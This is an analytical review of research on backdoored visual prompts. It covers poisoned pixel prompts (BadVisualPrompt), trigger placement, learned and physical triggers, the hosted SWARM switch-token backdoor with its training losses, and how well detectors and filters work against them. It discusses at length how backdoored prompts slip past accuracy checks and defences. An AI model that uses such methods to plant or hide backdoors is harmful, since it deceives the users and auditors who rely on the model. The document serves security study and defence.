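| CLIP | EuroSAT | 96.91 | 96.46 | 99.94 | 98.95 |
| CLIP | SVHN | 90.88 | 90.34 | 100.00 | 99.95 |

With one target, the attack succeeded on at least 99.5% of images in all twelve combinations. The backdoor had little effect on clean accuracy. Five backdoored prompts did slightly better than their clean counterparts, and the largest loss was 3.22 points, for the Instagram model on house numbers. Huang and colleagues put the loss on CIFAR-10 at about 1.5%, but the largest CIFAR-10 loss in their main table is 1.15 points.

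The one clearly weak result is the 78.47% for ResNet-50 on EuroSAT with three targets. Most of the shortfall comes from one target class, where the rate was only 47.11%. If 78.47% is a plain average, the other two classes averaged about 94%. Huang and colleagues note that the weak class has the fewest training images, 1,600, and that this backbone does not generalise very well on EuroSAT. The shortage of images cannot fully explain the result, because the other three backbones had the same images and reached at least 95%.

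The attack rarely needed the full 5% poisoning ratio, since its success rate usually levelled off below 3%. It also usually levelled off once the trigger reached 2 × 2 pixels. CLIP was generally the easiest backbone to attack, but very small triggers could fail on it. On EuroSAT, whose images are 64 × 64 pixels, a 2 × 2 black-and-white trigger succeeded only 13.80% of the time, while an all-white trigger of the same size succeeded 98.65% of the time. Huang and colleagues suggest that a tiny patterned trigger is too poor a signal for CLIP to learn.

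### What a user who tests the prompt would see

The first row of the table covers a CIFAR-10 prompt for ResNet-50. A user who tests the backdoored prompt on the dataset's 10,000 test images would see 5,475 classified correctly, compared with 5,499 for a clean prompt, a difference of 24 images or 0.24 percentage points.

A test on a limited number of images measures accuracy only approximately, since another sample would contain a few more easy pictures or a few more hard ones. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n the number of test images. Here it is

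√(0.5499 × 0.4501 / 10,000) ≈ 0.005,

or half a percentage point. An honest prompt's measured accuracy would miss its true value by more than that about a third of the time, so a loss half that size is invisible. To detect a true drop of 0.24 points four times out of five, at the conventional 5% significance level, the user would need roughly 340,000 test images. The user would also have to know exactly how accurate an honest prompt is. Someone who turned to a provider for lack of data is more likely to have a few hundred spare images, and with 500 of them the standard error is 2.2 points.

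A user who somehow also had an honest prompt could run both on the same pictures and compare the answers one by one, which is a more sensitive test. Small differences would still be hard to interpret, because two honest training runs do not produce identical prompts. BiT-M's accuracy on SVHN was 1.56 points higher with the backdoor than without it. There is little reason to think that a backdoor helps a model read house numbers, so some of the differences in the table are probably variation between training runs. Huang and colleagues do not report how much their main results varied over repeated trainings. The 3.22-point loss on SVHN is far too large to be sampling error on a test set of 26,032 images, but a user who had only the backdoored prompt would see only an accuracy of 68.80%.

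The backdoored prompt assigned 99.94% of images with the trigger to "automobile", while the honest prompt assigned 9.33%. The honest prompt's figure evidently includes pictures that really show automobiles, which make up about a tenth of the test set. The rates for honest prompts on SVHN are about 20%, presumably because the digit 1 is common in house numbers. A user who knew the trigger could expose the backdoor with a handful of pictures.

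### The distance between trigger and prompt

In an ordinary backdoored network, the trigger's position makes little difference, because training can teach the network to recognise the trigger anywhere. A backdoored prompt, however, works with a backbone that has never learned the trigger. Huang and colleagues trained prompts for triggers in nine positions on CIFAR-10, and the attack did much worse with the trigger in the centre of the picture, except on CLIP.

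To find out why, they trained a new prompt for each of several trigger positions along the diagonal from the top left corner towards the middle. They used a larger trigger of 4 × 4 pixels, which covers 28 × 28 after enlargement. In the corner, the trigger lay entirely under the border and the attack success rate was 100%. When it was moved 28 pixels down and to the right, only 108 of its 784 pixels overlapped the border, but the rate was still 99.95%. The rate fell to 84.08% at the next position, where the trigger was 26 pixels from the border. With a gap of 54 pixels, it was 17.76%, not far above the roughly 10% expected from a prompt without a backdoor. Clean accuracy stayed between 52.59% and 54.24% throughout, so even the prompts that failed to learn the backdoor had learned their ordinary task.

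The attack also weakened with other prompt shapes as the trigger moved away from the prompt. With a strip along one edge, success fell from 99.93% to 68.07% at a gap of 19 pixels and 19.48% at 68 pixels. With an 80 × 80 pixel patch in the corner, success was 99.98% when the trigger lay under the patch but 21.64% at a gap of 18 pixels. The border still reached 84.08% at a greater distance, so the gap alone does not determine success. The border may do better because two of its sides run close to the trigger, while only the corner of the patch comes near it. The strip and the patch had clean accuracies of about 31% and 33%, too low for either to be a convincing product.

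Huang and colleagues found the same effect of distance with frequency-based label mapping but did not establish its cause. A likely explanation is that the trigger has to change how the network responds to the prompt, and the early layers of a convolutional network combine only neighbouring pixels. A trigger far from the prompt therefore cannot interact with it until later layers, when much of the detail is gone. The version of CLIP tested uses a vision transformer, which can mix information from the whole image in every layer. This would explain why CLIP was the exception, but it also differs from the other three models in its training data and its use of text, and the experiments do not separate these factors.

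The effect of distance limits where the attacker can place the trigger. Huang and colleagues note that a trigger that works only near the edge of the picture is easier for a defender to look for, so they tried to make central triggers work. Enlarging the trigger to 8 × 8 pixels or poisoning 15% of the images raised the success rate for ResNet-50 only to about 33%. Increasing λ worked better but substantially lowered clean accuracy. Attack success and clean accuracy had not conflicted in this way when the trigger lay under the border.

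### Learned triggers

Training the trigger along with the prompt did help. Huang and colleagues replaced the fixed black and white pattern with a trigger whose pixel values could be adjusted, like the prompt's. They alternated between adapting the prompt to the current trigger and adapting the trigger to the current prompt. This takes more computation, but the provider has to do it only once.

The table shows results, in per cent, on CIFAR-10 with a learned trigger in the centre of the picture. The accuracy and honest-prompt columns refer to the 4 × 4 trigger.

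| Backbone | Clean accuracy, backdoored prompt | Attack success, honest prompt | Attack success, backdoored prompt, 2 × 2 trigger | Attack success, backdoored prompt, 4 × 4 trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 54.76 | 26.60 | 28.33 | 61.56 |
| BiT-M | 62.22 | 27.35 | 87.71 | 96.40 |
| Instagram ResNeXt | 66.15 | 17.23 | 61.67 | 92.96 |
| CLIP | 92.86 | 9.97 | 99.82 | 99.94 |

With the larger trigger, the attack's success rate returned to above 92% on three backbones, with almost no loss of accuracy. On ResNet-50 it reached only 61.56%. Architecture alone does not explain this resistance, because BiT-M has the same architecture. The main difference between the two is that BiT-M was trained on more than ten times as many images. A success rate of 61.56% is still useful to an attacker who can submit as many pictures as needed, since one failed attempt matters little.

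The learned trigger also sent 26.60% of images to the target class when ResNet-50 was using a prompt without a backdoor, so part of its effect does not depend on the malicious prompt. *Attack on Prompt* (Nguyen, Tran and Ho, 2025) describes the same problem in a model with prompt tokens that learns a series of tasks from several data suppliers, one of them malicious. Its learned trigger could turn into adversarial noise, a pattern that causes errors even in a model nobody has tampered with. The paper attributes this to the standard loss, which rewards a trigger for pushing the target class's score far above all the others, and avoids it with a loss that evaluates each class separately.

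The fair measure of the backdoor in the prompt is therefore the difference between the two kinds of prompt. For the 4 × 4 trigger, this difference is 35 points with ResNet-50, 69 with BiT-M, 76 with the Instagram model and 90 with CLIP. The distinction also matters in practice, because a user cannot escape adversarial noise by switching to an honest provider. However, Nguyen and colleagues point out that conventional defences against adversarial noise can weaken a trigger of this kind.

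### Low accuracy and small tasks

The experiments with the three image-only backbones are stronger evidence that the attack is possible than that it is a practical danger. Few users would accept a prompt that misclassifies 45% of CIFAR-10 images, with or without a backdoor, when even a linear probe on a smaller network does far better. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that visual prompts did not perform well enough in some settings but expected them to improve, and they since have. The CLIP results are more worrying because its prompts were over 90% accurate on all three datasets, which is good enough for some real uses, and the attack succeeded nearly every time with both fixed and learned triggers.

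All three tasks had only ten classes and used small pictures. Later experiments on larger tasks mostly use prompt tokens instead of pixel prompts, so they extend the finding but do not repeat it. *Exposing Functional Fusion* tests fixed prompt tokens, trained together with a faint learned trigger, on a vision transformer. The attack success rate was between 99.73% and 100% on six datasets, including ImageNet100 (100 object classes), Food101 (101 dishes) and UCF101 (101 human actions). Clean accuracy ranged from 70.39% on textures to 90.85% on ImageNet100. A prompt backdoor therefore does not require a task with few classes or a poor classifier. The test compares the fixed tokens with a more elaborate malicious module, not with tokens trained without a backdoor, so it does not show how much the backdoor reduced accuracy.

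Object detection seems to be harder to attack, because a detector has to locate every object in a picture as well as classify it. Raj and Arora (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning*, consider a user who sends a few hundred annotated pictures to an outside party for prompt training. They attacked Grounding DINO, which detects whatever objects a text names, by placing a learned trigger on each object, a tenth as wide and as high as the object. With prompt tokens on the image side only, the detector mistook 26% of objects for the target class on thermal images, between 45% and 82% on four other datasets, and 100% on mushrooms. The mushroom figure means little because that dataset has just five validation images.

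Raj and Arora trained every prompt three times, and the standard deviation of these rates never exceeded five percentage points. The large differences between datasets are therefore unlikely to be due to chance variation in training. When they also added learned text prompts, the lowest rate rose to 75%.

### Triggers outside the computer

Huang and colleagues inserted their triggers digitally, with every pixel in exactly the right place. An attacker could do the same with a system that accepts uploads, but would have to put a physical object in front of the camera if the system takes its own photographs.

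Research on ordinary backdoored models gives some idea of how much an attack could depend on the trigger's position. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a 3 × 3 trigger in one corner. The attack success rate fell from 100% to below 50% when they moved the trigger by two or three pixels at test time, and to about 1% when they flipped the image horizontally. The effect of distance in BadVisualPrompt is a different problem, because the trigger there was in the same place during training and testing.

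An attacker can prepare for such changes by randomly flipping, shrinking and shifting the poisoned images during training. When Li and colleagues did this, the success rate for flipped images returned to 100%. They also printed a few images with the trigger and photographed the prints from near and far. In this small test, the standard attack failed, but the strengthened version produced the target class every time.

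Other researchers have used real objects as triggers. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) tested seven common objects. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) concludes from such work that objects such as sunglasses, stickers and Post-it notes can be highly effective triggers, but that their success depends on placement, viewpoint and image quality. *BadCLIP++* (2026) tested printed stickers on more than ten kinds of object, including fruit, dishes and food packages. The photographs varied in angle, distance and lighting, and some of the stickers were bent or partly covered. All these studies put the backdoor in the model, not in a prompt.

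A physical attack on a border prompt would also be harder because a sticker on a road sign or a package usually appears near the middle of the photograph, where people point the camera, while the prompt is at the edge. The fixed trigger failed in the middle position on the three convolutional backbones. It did not have this problem on CLIP, so a prompt for CLIP would be the obvious choice for a first physical test.

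## Whether a user can detect or remove the backdoor: the 2023 tests

Measuring accuracy does not reveal BadVisualPrompt, so a cautious user needs a method designed to detect or disable backdoors. Huang and colleagues tested seven such methods. Six came from earlier work on whole models: Neural Cleanse, MNTD, SentiNet, STRIP, Fine-Pruning and DAPAS. The seventh, which they designed themselves, is a detector that examines only the prompt.

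A backdoor is easier for the defender to locate in this setting because both sides can download the same clean backbone. If the prompted model shows signs of a backdoor, the backdoor must be in the prompt. Huang and colleagues tested the defences against the fixed trigger in the corner of the picture and, in an appendix, against a learned 4 × 4 trigger in the centre.

### Reconstructing the trigger

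Neural Cleanse looks for a backdoor by trying to rebuild its trigger. The defender doesn't know the target class, so for each class the method searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign nearly all images to that class. It adjusts a mask m, which sets how strongly each pixel changes, and a pattern Δ, which supplies the new colours. An image x becomes (1 − m)·x + m·Δ, and the sum of the mask's values measures the size of the change.

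Most classes need a large pattern because it has to make images of every other class look like that class, such as making ships and frogs look like horses. The target class of a backdoor should need only a pattern about as small as the real trigger. The defender therefore calculates an anomaly index, which compares the size of each class's pattern with the sizes for the other classes, and treats the model as backdoored if the index is above 2.

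Huang and colleagues trained five clean and five backdoored CIFAR-10 prompts to test whether the backdoor could be detected. With the recommended threshold, Neural Cleanse missed too many backdoored prompts on the three image-only backbones and raised too many false alarms on CLIP. It also failed with learned triggers. Five prompts of each kind are too few to measure error rates well, because each prompt changes the rate by 20 percentage points. A method that catches only 55% of backdoored prompts would catch all five in about one test out of twenty.

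The reconstructed patterns were sometimes more informative than the index. In one case the index was 1.82, so the method judged the prompt clean, but the pattern was in the bottom right corner, where the trigger was. In another, the index was 3.73 and the method correctly flagged the prompt, but the pattern was in the wrong place. Huang and colleagues found such conflicts about half the time. A user who inspected the patterns might therefore catch some backdoors that the threshold misses, but could not treat a high index as proof.

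Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) note in *CLIP-Inspector* that searches of this kind can settle on adversarial noise instead of a planted trigger, which is a likely source of false alarms. Neural Cleanse also needs hardware similar to that used for prompt training, since both work backwards through the whole backbone, and this is a practical drawback for the typical customer of a prompt service.

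### Learning from example prompts

MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection) trains a neural network to tell backdoored models from clean ones. The defender collects many models of both kinds and sends them all the same query images, and the detector learns from the class probabilities they return. Training also adjusts the query images to bring out the differences between the two kinds. To check a new model, the defender needs only the class probabilities it returns for the final query images, so in principle the method could also check a prompt that never leaves the provider's server.

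For this test, Huang and colleagues trained 680 CIFAR-10 prompts for CLIP, half of them with a backdoor. The backdoored prompts varied in poisoning ratio (0.5% to 10%), trigger size (1 × 1 to 5 × 5 pixels) and trigger position (nine places). In the easier version, they trained the detector on a random 60% of the prompts and tested it on the other 40%. In the harder version, they trained it on 180 backdoored prompts with the trigger in the bottom right corner and 180 clean ones, then tested it on 160 backdoored prompts with the trigger elsewhere.

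The usual measure for such a detector is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots detections against false alarms. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored prompt scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1.0 means perfect separation. MNTD reached 1.0 in the easier version and 0.995 in the harder one.

The new detector is a small four-layer convolutional network that receives the prompt on a black background and classifies it as clean or backdoored, without running the backbone. Huang and colleagues trained and tested it in the same two ways, and its accuracy was 100% both times. It made no errors on 160 backdoored prompts, so the true miss rate for prompts of this kind is probably below 2%.

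Huang and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which marks the parts of an image that most influence a network's decision, to find out what the detector network had learned. The marked area covered the whole border for clean prompts but only a few local regions for backdoored ones. These regions did not overlap with the trigger's position, so they infer that the prompt stores the backdoor somewhere other than around the trigger. However, the maps show only which differences the detector uses, and these may not be the values that make the backdoor work.

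Some of those differences could come from the training procedure. An honest provider minimises one loss, while the malicious provider minimises the sum of two, which may change the size of the updates and leave a trace in the finished prompt. If the detector relies on that trace, it could do worse on prompts from a provider who uses different settings. The experiments cannot rule this out, because all 680 prompts came from the same laboratory and were made for the same task and backbone.

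Both detectors also did perfectly with learned triggers, this time after training on six trigger positions. Huang and colleagues write that one position did not provide enough training data. The problem may have been the number of prompts more than the number of positions, since they had only 180 backdoored prompts across all nine positions, or about 20 for each. In a separate experiment with fixed triggers, which they repeated ten times for each training set size, both detectors needed about 60 example prompts to become reliable. With fewer, the results varied widely between runs.

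MNTD does not succeed against every attack on visual prompting. Yang, Wen and colleagues later found that MNTD, Neural Cleanse and four other defences were largely ineffective when the backdoor was in the backbone.

### Checking each image

A user can also accept a suspicious prompt and check every incoming image for a trigger. This check can miss a trigger or wrongly reject an ordinary image, which the user then has to discard or classify some other way.

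SentiNet relies on the fact that a small trigger dominates the model's decision. It uses Grad-CAM to find the most influential regions of the image, cuts them out and pastes them onto 100 clean images. If the model gives most of these images the same wrong answer, the cut-out is probably a trigger. Because a cut-out could also change the answers by covering objects in the clean images, SentiNet also fills the same regions with random noise and measures the model's confidence. It compares the two measurements with those from 400 clean images and rejects any image whose measurements fall too far outside their range.

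STRIP does not need to locate anything. It blends the incoming image with each of 100 randomly chosen clean images and runs the model on all the blends. An ordinary picture of a ship becomes hard to recognise when a dog or a truck shows through it, so the predictions change from blend to blend. A strong trigger keeps producing the target class. STRIP measures this with the entropy of the predictions, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of class i. With ten classes, the entropy is 2.30 when all are equally likely, but only about 0.08 when one class has a probability of 99% and the others share the rest. STRIP averages the entropy over the blends and rejects the image if the result is unusually low. (The paper's appendix states this rule the wrong way round, apparently by mistake.)

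Huang and colleagues tested SentiNet on 1,000 clean images and 1,000 with the trigger, and STRIP on 2,000 of each. They set STRIP's threshold on a separate group of 2,000 clean images so that it rejected 1% of them. The table gives the error rates as percentages.

| Trigger | Backbone | SentiNet, triggers missed | SentiNet, clean images rejected | STRIP, triggers missed | STRIP, clean images rejected |
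|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, corner | ResNet-50 | 0.00 | 9.20 | 0.05 | 2.80 |
| Fixed, corner | BiT-M | 8.30 | 8.50 | 0.00 | 3.65 |
| Fixed, corner | Instagram ResNeXt | 1.00 | 11.30 | 0.25 | 3.20 |
| Fixed, corner | CLIP | 35.20 | 9.10 | 1.35 | 1.15 |
| Learned, centre | ResNet-50 | 37.10 | 12.20 | 87.20 | 2.65 |
| Learned, centre | BiT-M | 63.80 | 8.10 | 5.00 | 2.90 |
| Learned, centre | Instagram ResNeXt | 74.40 | 8.70 | 7.75 | 3.25 |
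| Learned, centre | CLIP | 99.70 | 6.50 | 3.30 | 1.15 |

SentiNet rejected about a tenth of the clean images and missed more than a third of the triggers on CLIP, the only backbone whose prompts were accurate enough to attract users. Whenever it missed a fixed trigger, Grad-CAM had failed to locate the trigger accurately. Learned triggers in the centre were even harder to locate, and SentiNet missed nearly all of them on CLIP.

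STRIP did very well against the fixed trigger. Its worst result was on CLIP, where it missed 27 of 2,000 images (1.35%). It needs only a stock of clean images and the model's class probabilities, not example prompts or access to the backbone's internals. Its main drawback is computing time, because every image requires 100 extra runs of the model. This would burden a busy website, but hardly a laboratory that classifies a few hundred pictures a day.

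STRIP's 87.20% miss rate in the table comes from a deliberately weaker attack. Huang and colleagues reasoned that both filters work only if the trigger is strong enough to control the prediction on many different images, so they tried the learned trigger on ResNet-50, where the attack succeeded only 61.56% of the time. On the other three backbones, the same kind of trigger in the same position succeeded more than 92% of the time, and STRIP missed at most 7.75% of the images. The attack's weakness therefore seems to affect STRIP's miss rate more than the trigger's position or the fact that it is learned.

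On ResNet-50, STRIP missed 87.20% of the images with the trigger, but the attack failed on 38.44% of them, and missing those does no harm. Even if STRIP missed all of these harmless images, 87.20 − 38.44 = 48.76% of the images with the trigger would still pass the filter and get the wrong answer. The share could be as high as about 62% if STRIP missed every image on which the attack worked. An attacker who can keep submitting images would therefore need only about two attempts on average. STRIP remains a good defence against strong triggers, but a user cannot know in advance how strong the trigger will be.

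The user also doesn't know whether there is a trigger to find. *Prompting the Unseen* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), by a different group, tested two newer image filters, TeCo and SCALE-UP. On a network with a simple patch backdoor, the filters had AUCs of 0.81 and 0.79, but on a clean network these fell to 0.45 and 0.51, no better than guessing. The pattern has no effect on a clean network, so the filters have nothing to detect, and every image they reject is lost without any benefit. The paper therefore recommends checking the model first and filtering images only if it has a backdoor and the user must still rely on it.

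### Removing the backdoor

Finding another provider takes time and money, so a user who suspects a prompt might prefer to repair it. Fine-Pruning, which was designed for whole networks, removes the neurons least active on clean images in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. Huang and colleagues could not prune a frozen backbone, so they pruned the prompt, deleting the pixels with the lowest absolute values first.

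On the three image-only backbones, deleting parts of the prompt did not remove the backdoor without also damaging the useful part. The attack success rate began to fall substantially only after more than 70% of the prompt was deleted, and clean accuracy fell sharply at the same point. The result was the same with learned triggers.

CLIP kept almost all its accuracy throughout the pruning test, even when the entire prompt was deleted, and with it the backdoor. But the prompt can have added very little in the first place, because the test apparently used CIFAR-10, a set of images of everyday objects that CLIP can already recognise from its text phrases alone. A user who bought the prompt would have taken on the risk of a backdoor for almost no benefit.

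The result would be very different on satellite images or house numbers, where Bahng and colleagues found that CLIP did poorly without a pixel prompt. Deleting the prompt would stop the attack, but the user would also lose the benefit of the service. Any user of CLIP can easily measure this benefit by classifying some labelled images with and without the prompt. The comparison shows whether the prompt is useful enough to justify a closer inspection, but it does not reveal a backdoor.

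DAPAS cleans the images instead. It uses a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to restore disturbed images. The defender trains it on pairs of clean and disturbed images, then passes every incoming image through it to remove the trigger along with other disturbances. Huang and colleagues trained one version with random noise and another with the attacker's exact trigger. A real user would not have the trigger, so the second version is the best case for the defence. The table shows the results for the fixed trigger, in per cent.

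| Backbone | Clean accuracy without DAPAS | Clean accuracy, trained on noise | Attack success without DAPAS | Attack success, trained on noise | Attack success, trained on the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 54.24 | 16.57 | 99.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BiT-M | 61.75 | 17.20 | 100.00 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Instagram ResNeXt | 63.94 | 17.64 | 99.36 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| CLIP | 92.66 | 40.65 | 99.99 | 4.84 | 4.56 |

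DAPAS nearly ends the attack, but it also makes the classifier useless. The classifier's accuracy of 16.57% is little better than the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. The figures for honest prompts suggest that the test included genuine automobiles. If so, a working classifier would show an attack success rate of about 10% even without an attack, so the rate of 0.00% means that the ResNet-50 model could no longer recognise an automobile.

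The denoiser may destroy the prompt along with the trigger, since both are artificial patterns added to the photograph. It probably damages the photographs too, because CLIP lost hardly any accuracy without its prompt but lost 52 percentage points with DAPAS. DAPAS also failed to stop the attack on CLIP when the learned trigger was in the centre. The attack still succeeded 53.42% of the time against the version trained on noise and 24.38% of the time against the version trained on the trigger, while clean accuracy fell to between 40% and 43%.

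Huang and colleagues did not test whether the user could overwrite the backdoor by training the prompt further on clean images. Ren and colleagues later tried further training and pruning on pixel prompts whose backdoor served as an ownership mark, and report that the mark is robust to both. In *BAPLe++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) studied learned text prompts for medical image models. They left the suspect prompt unchanged and trained a new one on a small set of clean, labelled images, rewarding both correct answers and distance from the suspect prompt. This suppressed the backdoor more consistently than four ways of cleaning the images, including blurring and JPEG compression, and usually preserved accuracy.

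Nobody appears to have tried this method on pixel prompts, which usually need far more training than text prompts learned from a few examples per class. The method also requires the user to train a prompt, which is the task they wanted to outsource.

### Who could afford a detector

Huang and colleagues conclude that all seven defences are "either ineffective or impractical". Their results support this for Neural Cleanse, SentiNet, pruning and DAPAS. For STRIP, the conclusion is based on one weakened attack on a backbone whose prompt misclassifies 45% of ordinary images. The two detectors that learn from examples were almost perfect, so the only argument against them is the resources they require.

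Training one CIFAR-10 prompt took about 7 hours on a cluster with eight A100s, which are graphics processors (GPUs) used for machine learning. Sixty prompts trained one after another would take about 420 hours, or 17.5 days. At the reported training times for the other two datasets, sixty prompts would take 180 hours for satellite images and 660 for house numbers. Huang and colleagues do not state how many GPUs each prompt used. If each used one, the CIFAR-10 prompts would require 420 GPU-hours, and the cluster could finish them in a little over two days. If each used all eight, they would require 3,360 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of two dollars per GPU-hour, the sixty CIFAR-10 prompts would cost between $840 and $6,720.

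This is a modest sum for a company, but anyone who can train sixty prompts can instead train one clean prompt themselves. Huang and colleagues' objection to such checks is therefore convincing for a single user with a single task.

It is less convincing for an auditor or a marketplace, which could train one detector and use it for many customers. Over 1,000 prompts, 420 hours of training averages about 25 minutes per prompt, and running the detector takes almost no time. A marketplace for ready-made prompts could check each one before listing it, so users would need no machine-learning skills.

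Whether this works depends on how far a detector generalises, which the tests hardly measured. Both detectors were trained on CIFAR-10 prompts for CLIP and tested on other CIFAR-10 prompts for CLIP. Many sellers in a marketplace may offer prompts for the same popular task, but a provider that trains prompts to order gets a different dataset from each customer. If each dataset required its own sixty examples, the auditor could not reuse them for other customers. The auditor would also need each customer's labelled images to train the examples, which would expose the images to another company.

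Even a good detector could raise too many false alarms if malicious prompts are rare. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 prompts on a marketplace have a backdoor, and the detector catches all of them but wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. It would flag about 110 prompts, only 10 of them malicious. The marketplace could examine the flagged prompts by other means, but it could not simply ban their sellers. Tests on a few hundred prompts are too small to show whether the false alarm rate is 1% or 0.1%.

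More seriously, nobody tried to evade these detectors. Huang and colleagues tested an attack that gets past STRIP and SentiNet, but none designed to make a backdoored prompt look like an honest one. A provider controls all of the prompt's training and, if an auditor's method is public, can test a prompt against it before delivery. The 100% accuracy has therefore been shown only for attackers who do not know about the detector or do not try to evade it. The tests also left out prompts with several backdoors, prompts of other shapes, and honest prompts that carry an ownership mark, which a detector might well mistake for malicious ones.

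Later work has reduced the number of example models needed for an audit, though not specifically for pixel prompts. BProm, the method in *Prompting the Unseen*, needs 20, compared with the 256 that the paper gives for MNTD. BProm trains a new visual prompt for a suspicious model and treats poor accuracy as a sign of a backdoor. This can expose a malicious backbone but not a malicious prompt, because the defender's own prompt replaces the suspect one.

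Jindal and colleagues' CLIP-Inspector needs no example models. They assume a customer receives a CLIP model with a learned prompt generator and passes it to an independent security firm. Like Neural Cleanse, the method searches for a trigger for each class, but it compares the triggers by how well they work rather than by how small they are. The firm adds faint noise to 1,000 unlabelled images, changing no pixel by more than 4 steps out of 255, and adjusts the noise to push all the images towards one class. If one class is much easier to reach than the others, the model probably has a backdoor. Checking 50 classes took less than an hour on one A100.

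The method judged 47 of 50 models correctly, catching 38 of the 40 with a backdoor and wrongly flagging one of the ten clean ones. Jindal and colleagues also built an attack specifically to evade it, but the auditor could still detect the backdoor, and the attack's success rate fell by 30 to 40%. The search doesn't require a text prompt, so an auditor could try it on a pixel prompt. All three errors occurred on tasks where the classes were hard to tell apart and accuracy was low, so the method might be less reliable for pixel prompts on image-only backbones than for the more accurate ones on CLIP.

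## A hosted prompt with a backdoor the provider can switch on, 2024

A host can change its prompt between queries, whereas a prompt file stays the same after a user tests it. At the CVPR conference in 2024, Yang, Bai and colleagues presented SWARM, an attack that exploits this with one extra prompt token, called the switch token.

Without the switch token, the model is in clean mode and classifies images correctly, even if they contain the trigger. When the host adds the token, the model enters backdoor mode and assigns images with the trigger to the target class, but still classifies other images correctly.

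### Training one model for two modes

In clean mode, the first layer of the vision transformer receives [x₀, P, E₀], where P is 50 ordinary prompt tokens. In backdoor mode, it receives [x₀, P, S, E₀], where S is the switch token. The trigger δ is noise over the whole image that changes each pixel value by at most 4 out of 255, so people do not notice it.

The provider trains P, S and δ together with three losses. Below, ℓ is the cross-entropy loss for a given set of tokens, an image and the answer that counts as right. The clean loss is

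L_clean = E[ℓ(P, x, y) + ℓ(P, x + δ, y)].

It rewards correct answers with the switch off, whether or not the image contains the trigger. It updates the ordinary tokens and the trigger, so training also makes the trigger harmless in this mode. The backdoor loss is

L_backdoor = E[ℓ(P, S, x, y) + ℓ(P, S, x + δ, t)].

With the switch on, training rewards the correct class y for ordinary images and the target class t for images with the trigger. It updates the switch token and the trigger but leaves the ordinary prompt tokens P unchanged, so that learning the backdoor cannot overwrite what those tokens have learned.

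Yang, Bai and colleagues found that with these two losses alone, the switch token made the model noticeably worse on ordinary images. They therefore added a feature distillation loss,

L_distil = E‖F(P, x) − F(P, S, x)‖,

where F is the list of features that the model passes to its final classifier. This loss updates only the switch token. It penalises any difference that the token makes to the features of ordinary images.

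The researchers also trained versions with parts of the design missing, using photographs of everyday objects (CIFAR-100), flowers and pets. Without a switch token, the same 50 tokens have to produce both the correct answer and the target class for the same triggered images, which is impossible. The model gave the target class for 66% to 70% of triggered images and the correct class for 24% to 26%, so nearly all of them apparently got one answer or the other. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 images without the trigger was 36.64%, compared with 76.36% for the full method with the switch on.

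Removing feature distillation did much less damage. Attack success stayed above 95%, while accuracy on ordinary images in backdoor mode fell by 6.6 percentage points on CIFAR-100, 3.7 on pets and 2.4 on flowers. The paper's text gives the drop as 10%, which is more than any figure in its table. Distillation mainly protects the attacker against a user who measures accuracy while backdoor mode is on. The learned trigger matters more, since accuracy in backdoor mode was only 28.21% on CIFAR-100 when random noise replaced it.

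### Results on 17 tasks

The main experiment used a ViT-Base backbone and 17 of the 19 tasks in VTAB-1k. For comparison, Yang, Bai and colleagues adapted four older attacks by poisoning 20% of the training images and training only the prompt tokens. BadNets places a small square in a corner of the image, Blended faintly mixes in a fixed pattern, WaNet warps the image slightly, and ISSBA uses a neural network to hide a message in each image. The table gives averages over the 17 tasks, in per cent.

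| Attack | Accuracy on ordinary images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.48 | – |
| SWARM, switch off | 61.50 | – |
| SWARM, switch on | 59.95 | 97.90 |
| ISSBA | 55.21 | 96.32 |
| BadNets | 52.55 | 88.53 |
| Blended | 51.78 | 84.76 |
| WaNet | 47.61 | 58.74 |

With the switch off, average accuracy on images with the trigger was 60.82%, so the trigger had little effect. The one clear exception was KITTI, a set of street scenes, where the trigger lowered accuracy from 69.20% to 62.59%. A user could not have exploited this weakness without knowing the trigger.

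The average accuracy of about 61% includes some tasks that the prompt barely learned. On one, identifying the angle of a toy, accuracy was only 11.96% without an attack. Nobody would buy such a prompt, so the results on easier tasks are more relevant to a real service. For satellite images, accuracy was 92.96% without an attack and 91.94% with the backdoor switched on, and the attack success rate was 96.52%. For flowers, the corresponding figures were 97.48%, 93.53% and 96.99%. The attack success rate was above 95% on all 17 tasks, and on CIFAR-100 it was also above 96% with two other backbones, one of them convolutional.

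The comparison with older attacks is weak evidence of what the switch contributes, because SWARM also has a learned trigger and a different training procedure. TUAP, which has a learned trigger but no switch, averaged 57.27% accuracy, higher than all four older attacks, and 92.39% attack success. *Exposing Functional Fusion* also reported near-perfect attack success with fixed prompt tokens and a learned trigger. The switch serves to hide the backdoor, and a provider does not need it to make the backdoor effective.

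### Detectors that looked while the switch was off

Yang, Bai and colleagues tested this with several image filters, including Scale-Up and TeCo. Scale-Up multiplies an image's pixel values by factors of up to 11 and counts how often the predicted class stays the same. An ordinary image washes out and soon changes class, while an image with a trigger tends to stay in the target class. TeCo applies blur, fog, JPEG compression and other damage at several strengths. An ordinary image withstands each kind about equally well, but a trigger may survive some kinds and not others, so the predictions change less evenly. Both filters need only predicted labels, so an API user can run them.

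On 3,000 clean and 3,000 triggered images from each of four datasets, Scale-Up had an average AUC of 0.49 against SWARM, no better than guessing. TeCo's AUC was lower for SWARM than for the other attacks in most cases. STRIP, set to reject 5% of clean images, missed more than 95% of triggered images, about as many as if it had rejected 5% of images at random.

These results follow largely from the set-up. The researchers measured attack success with the switch on but ran the filters with it off, when the trigger does nothing and there is no active backdoor to find. The test confirms that the service in clean mode behaves like a model without a backdoor, which is what the host needs if users test only before relying on it. Yang, Bai and colleagues give no figures for filters run with the switch on, so the test does not show whether a filter would detect the attack in progress.

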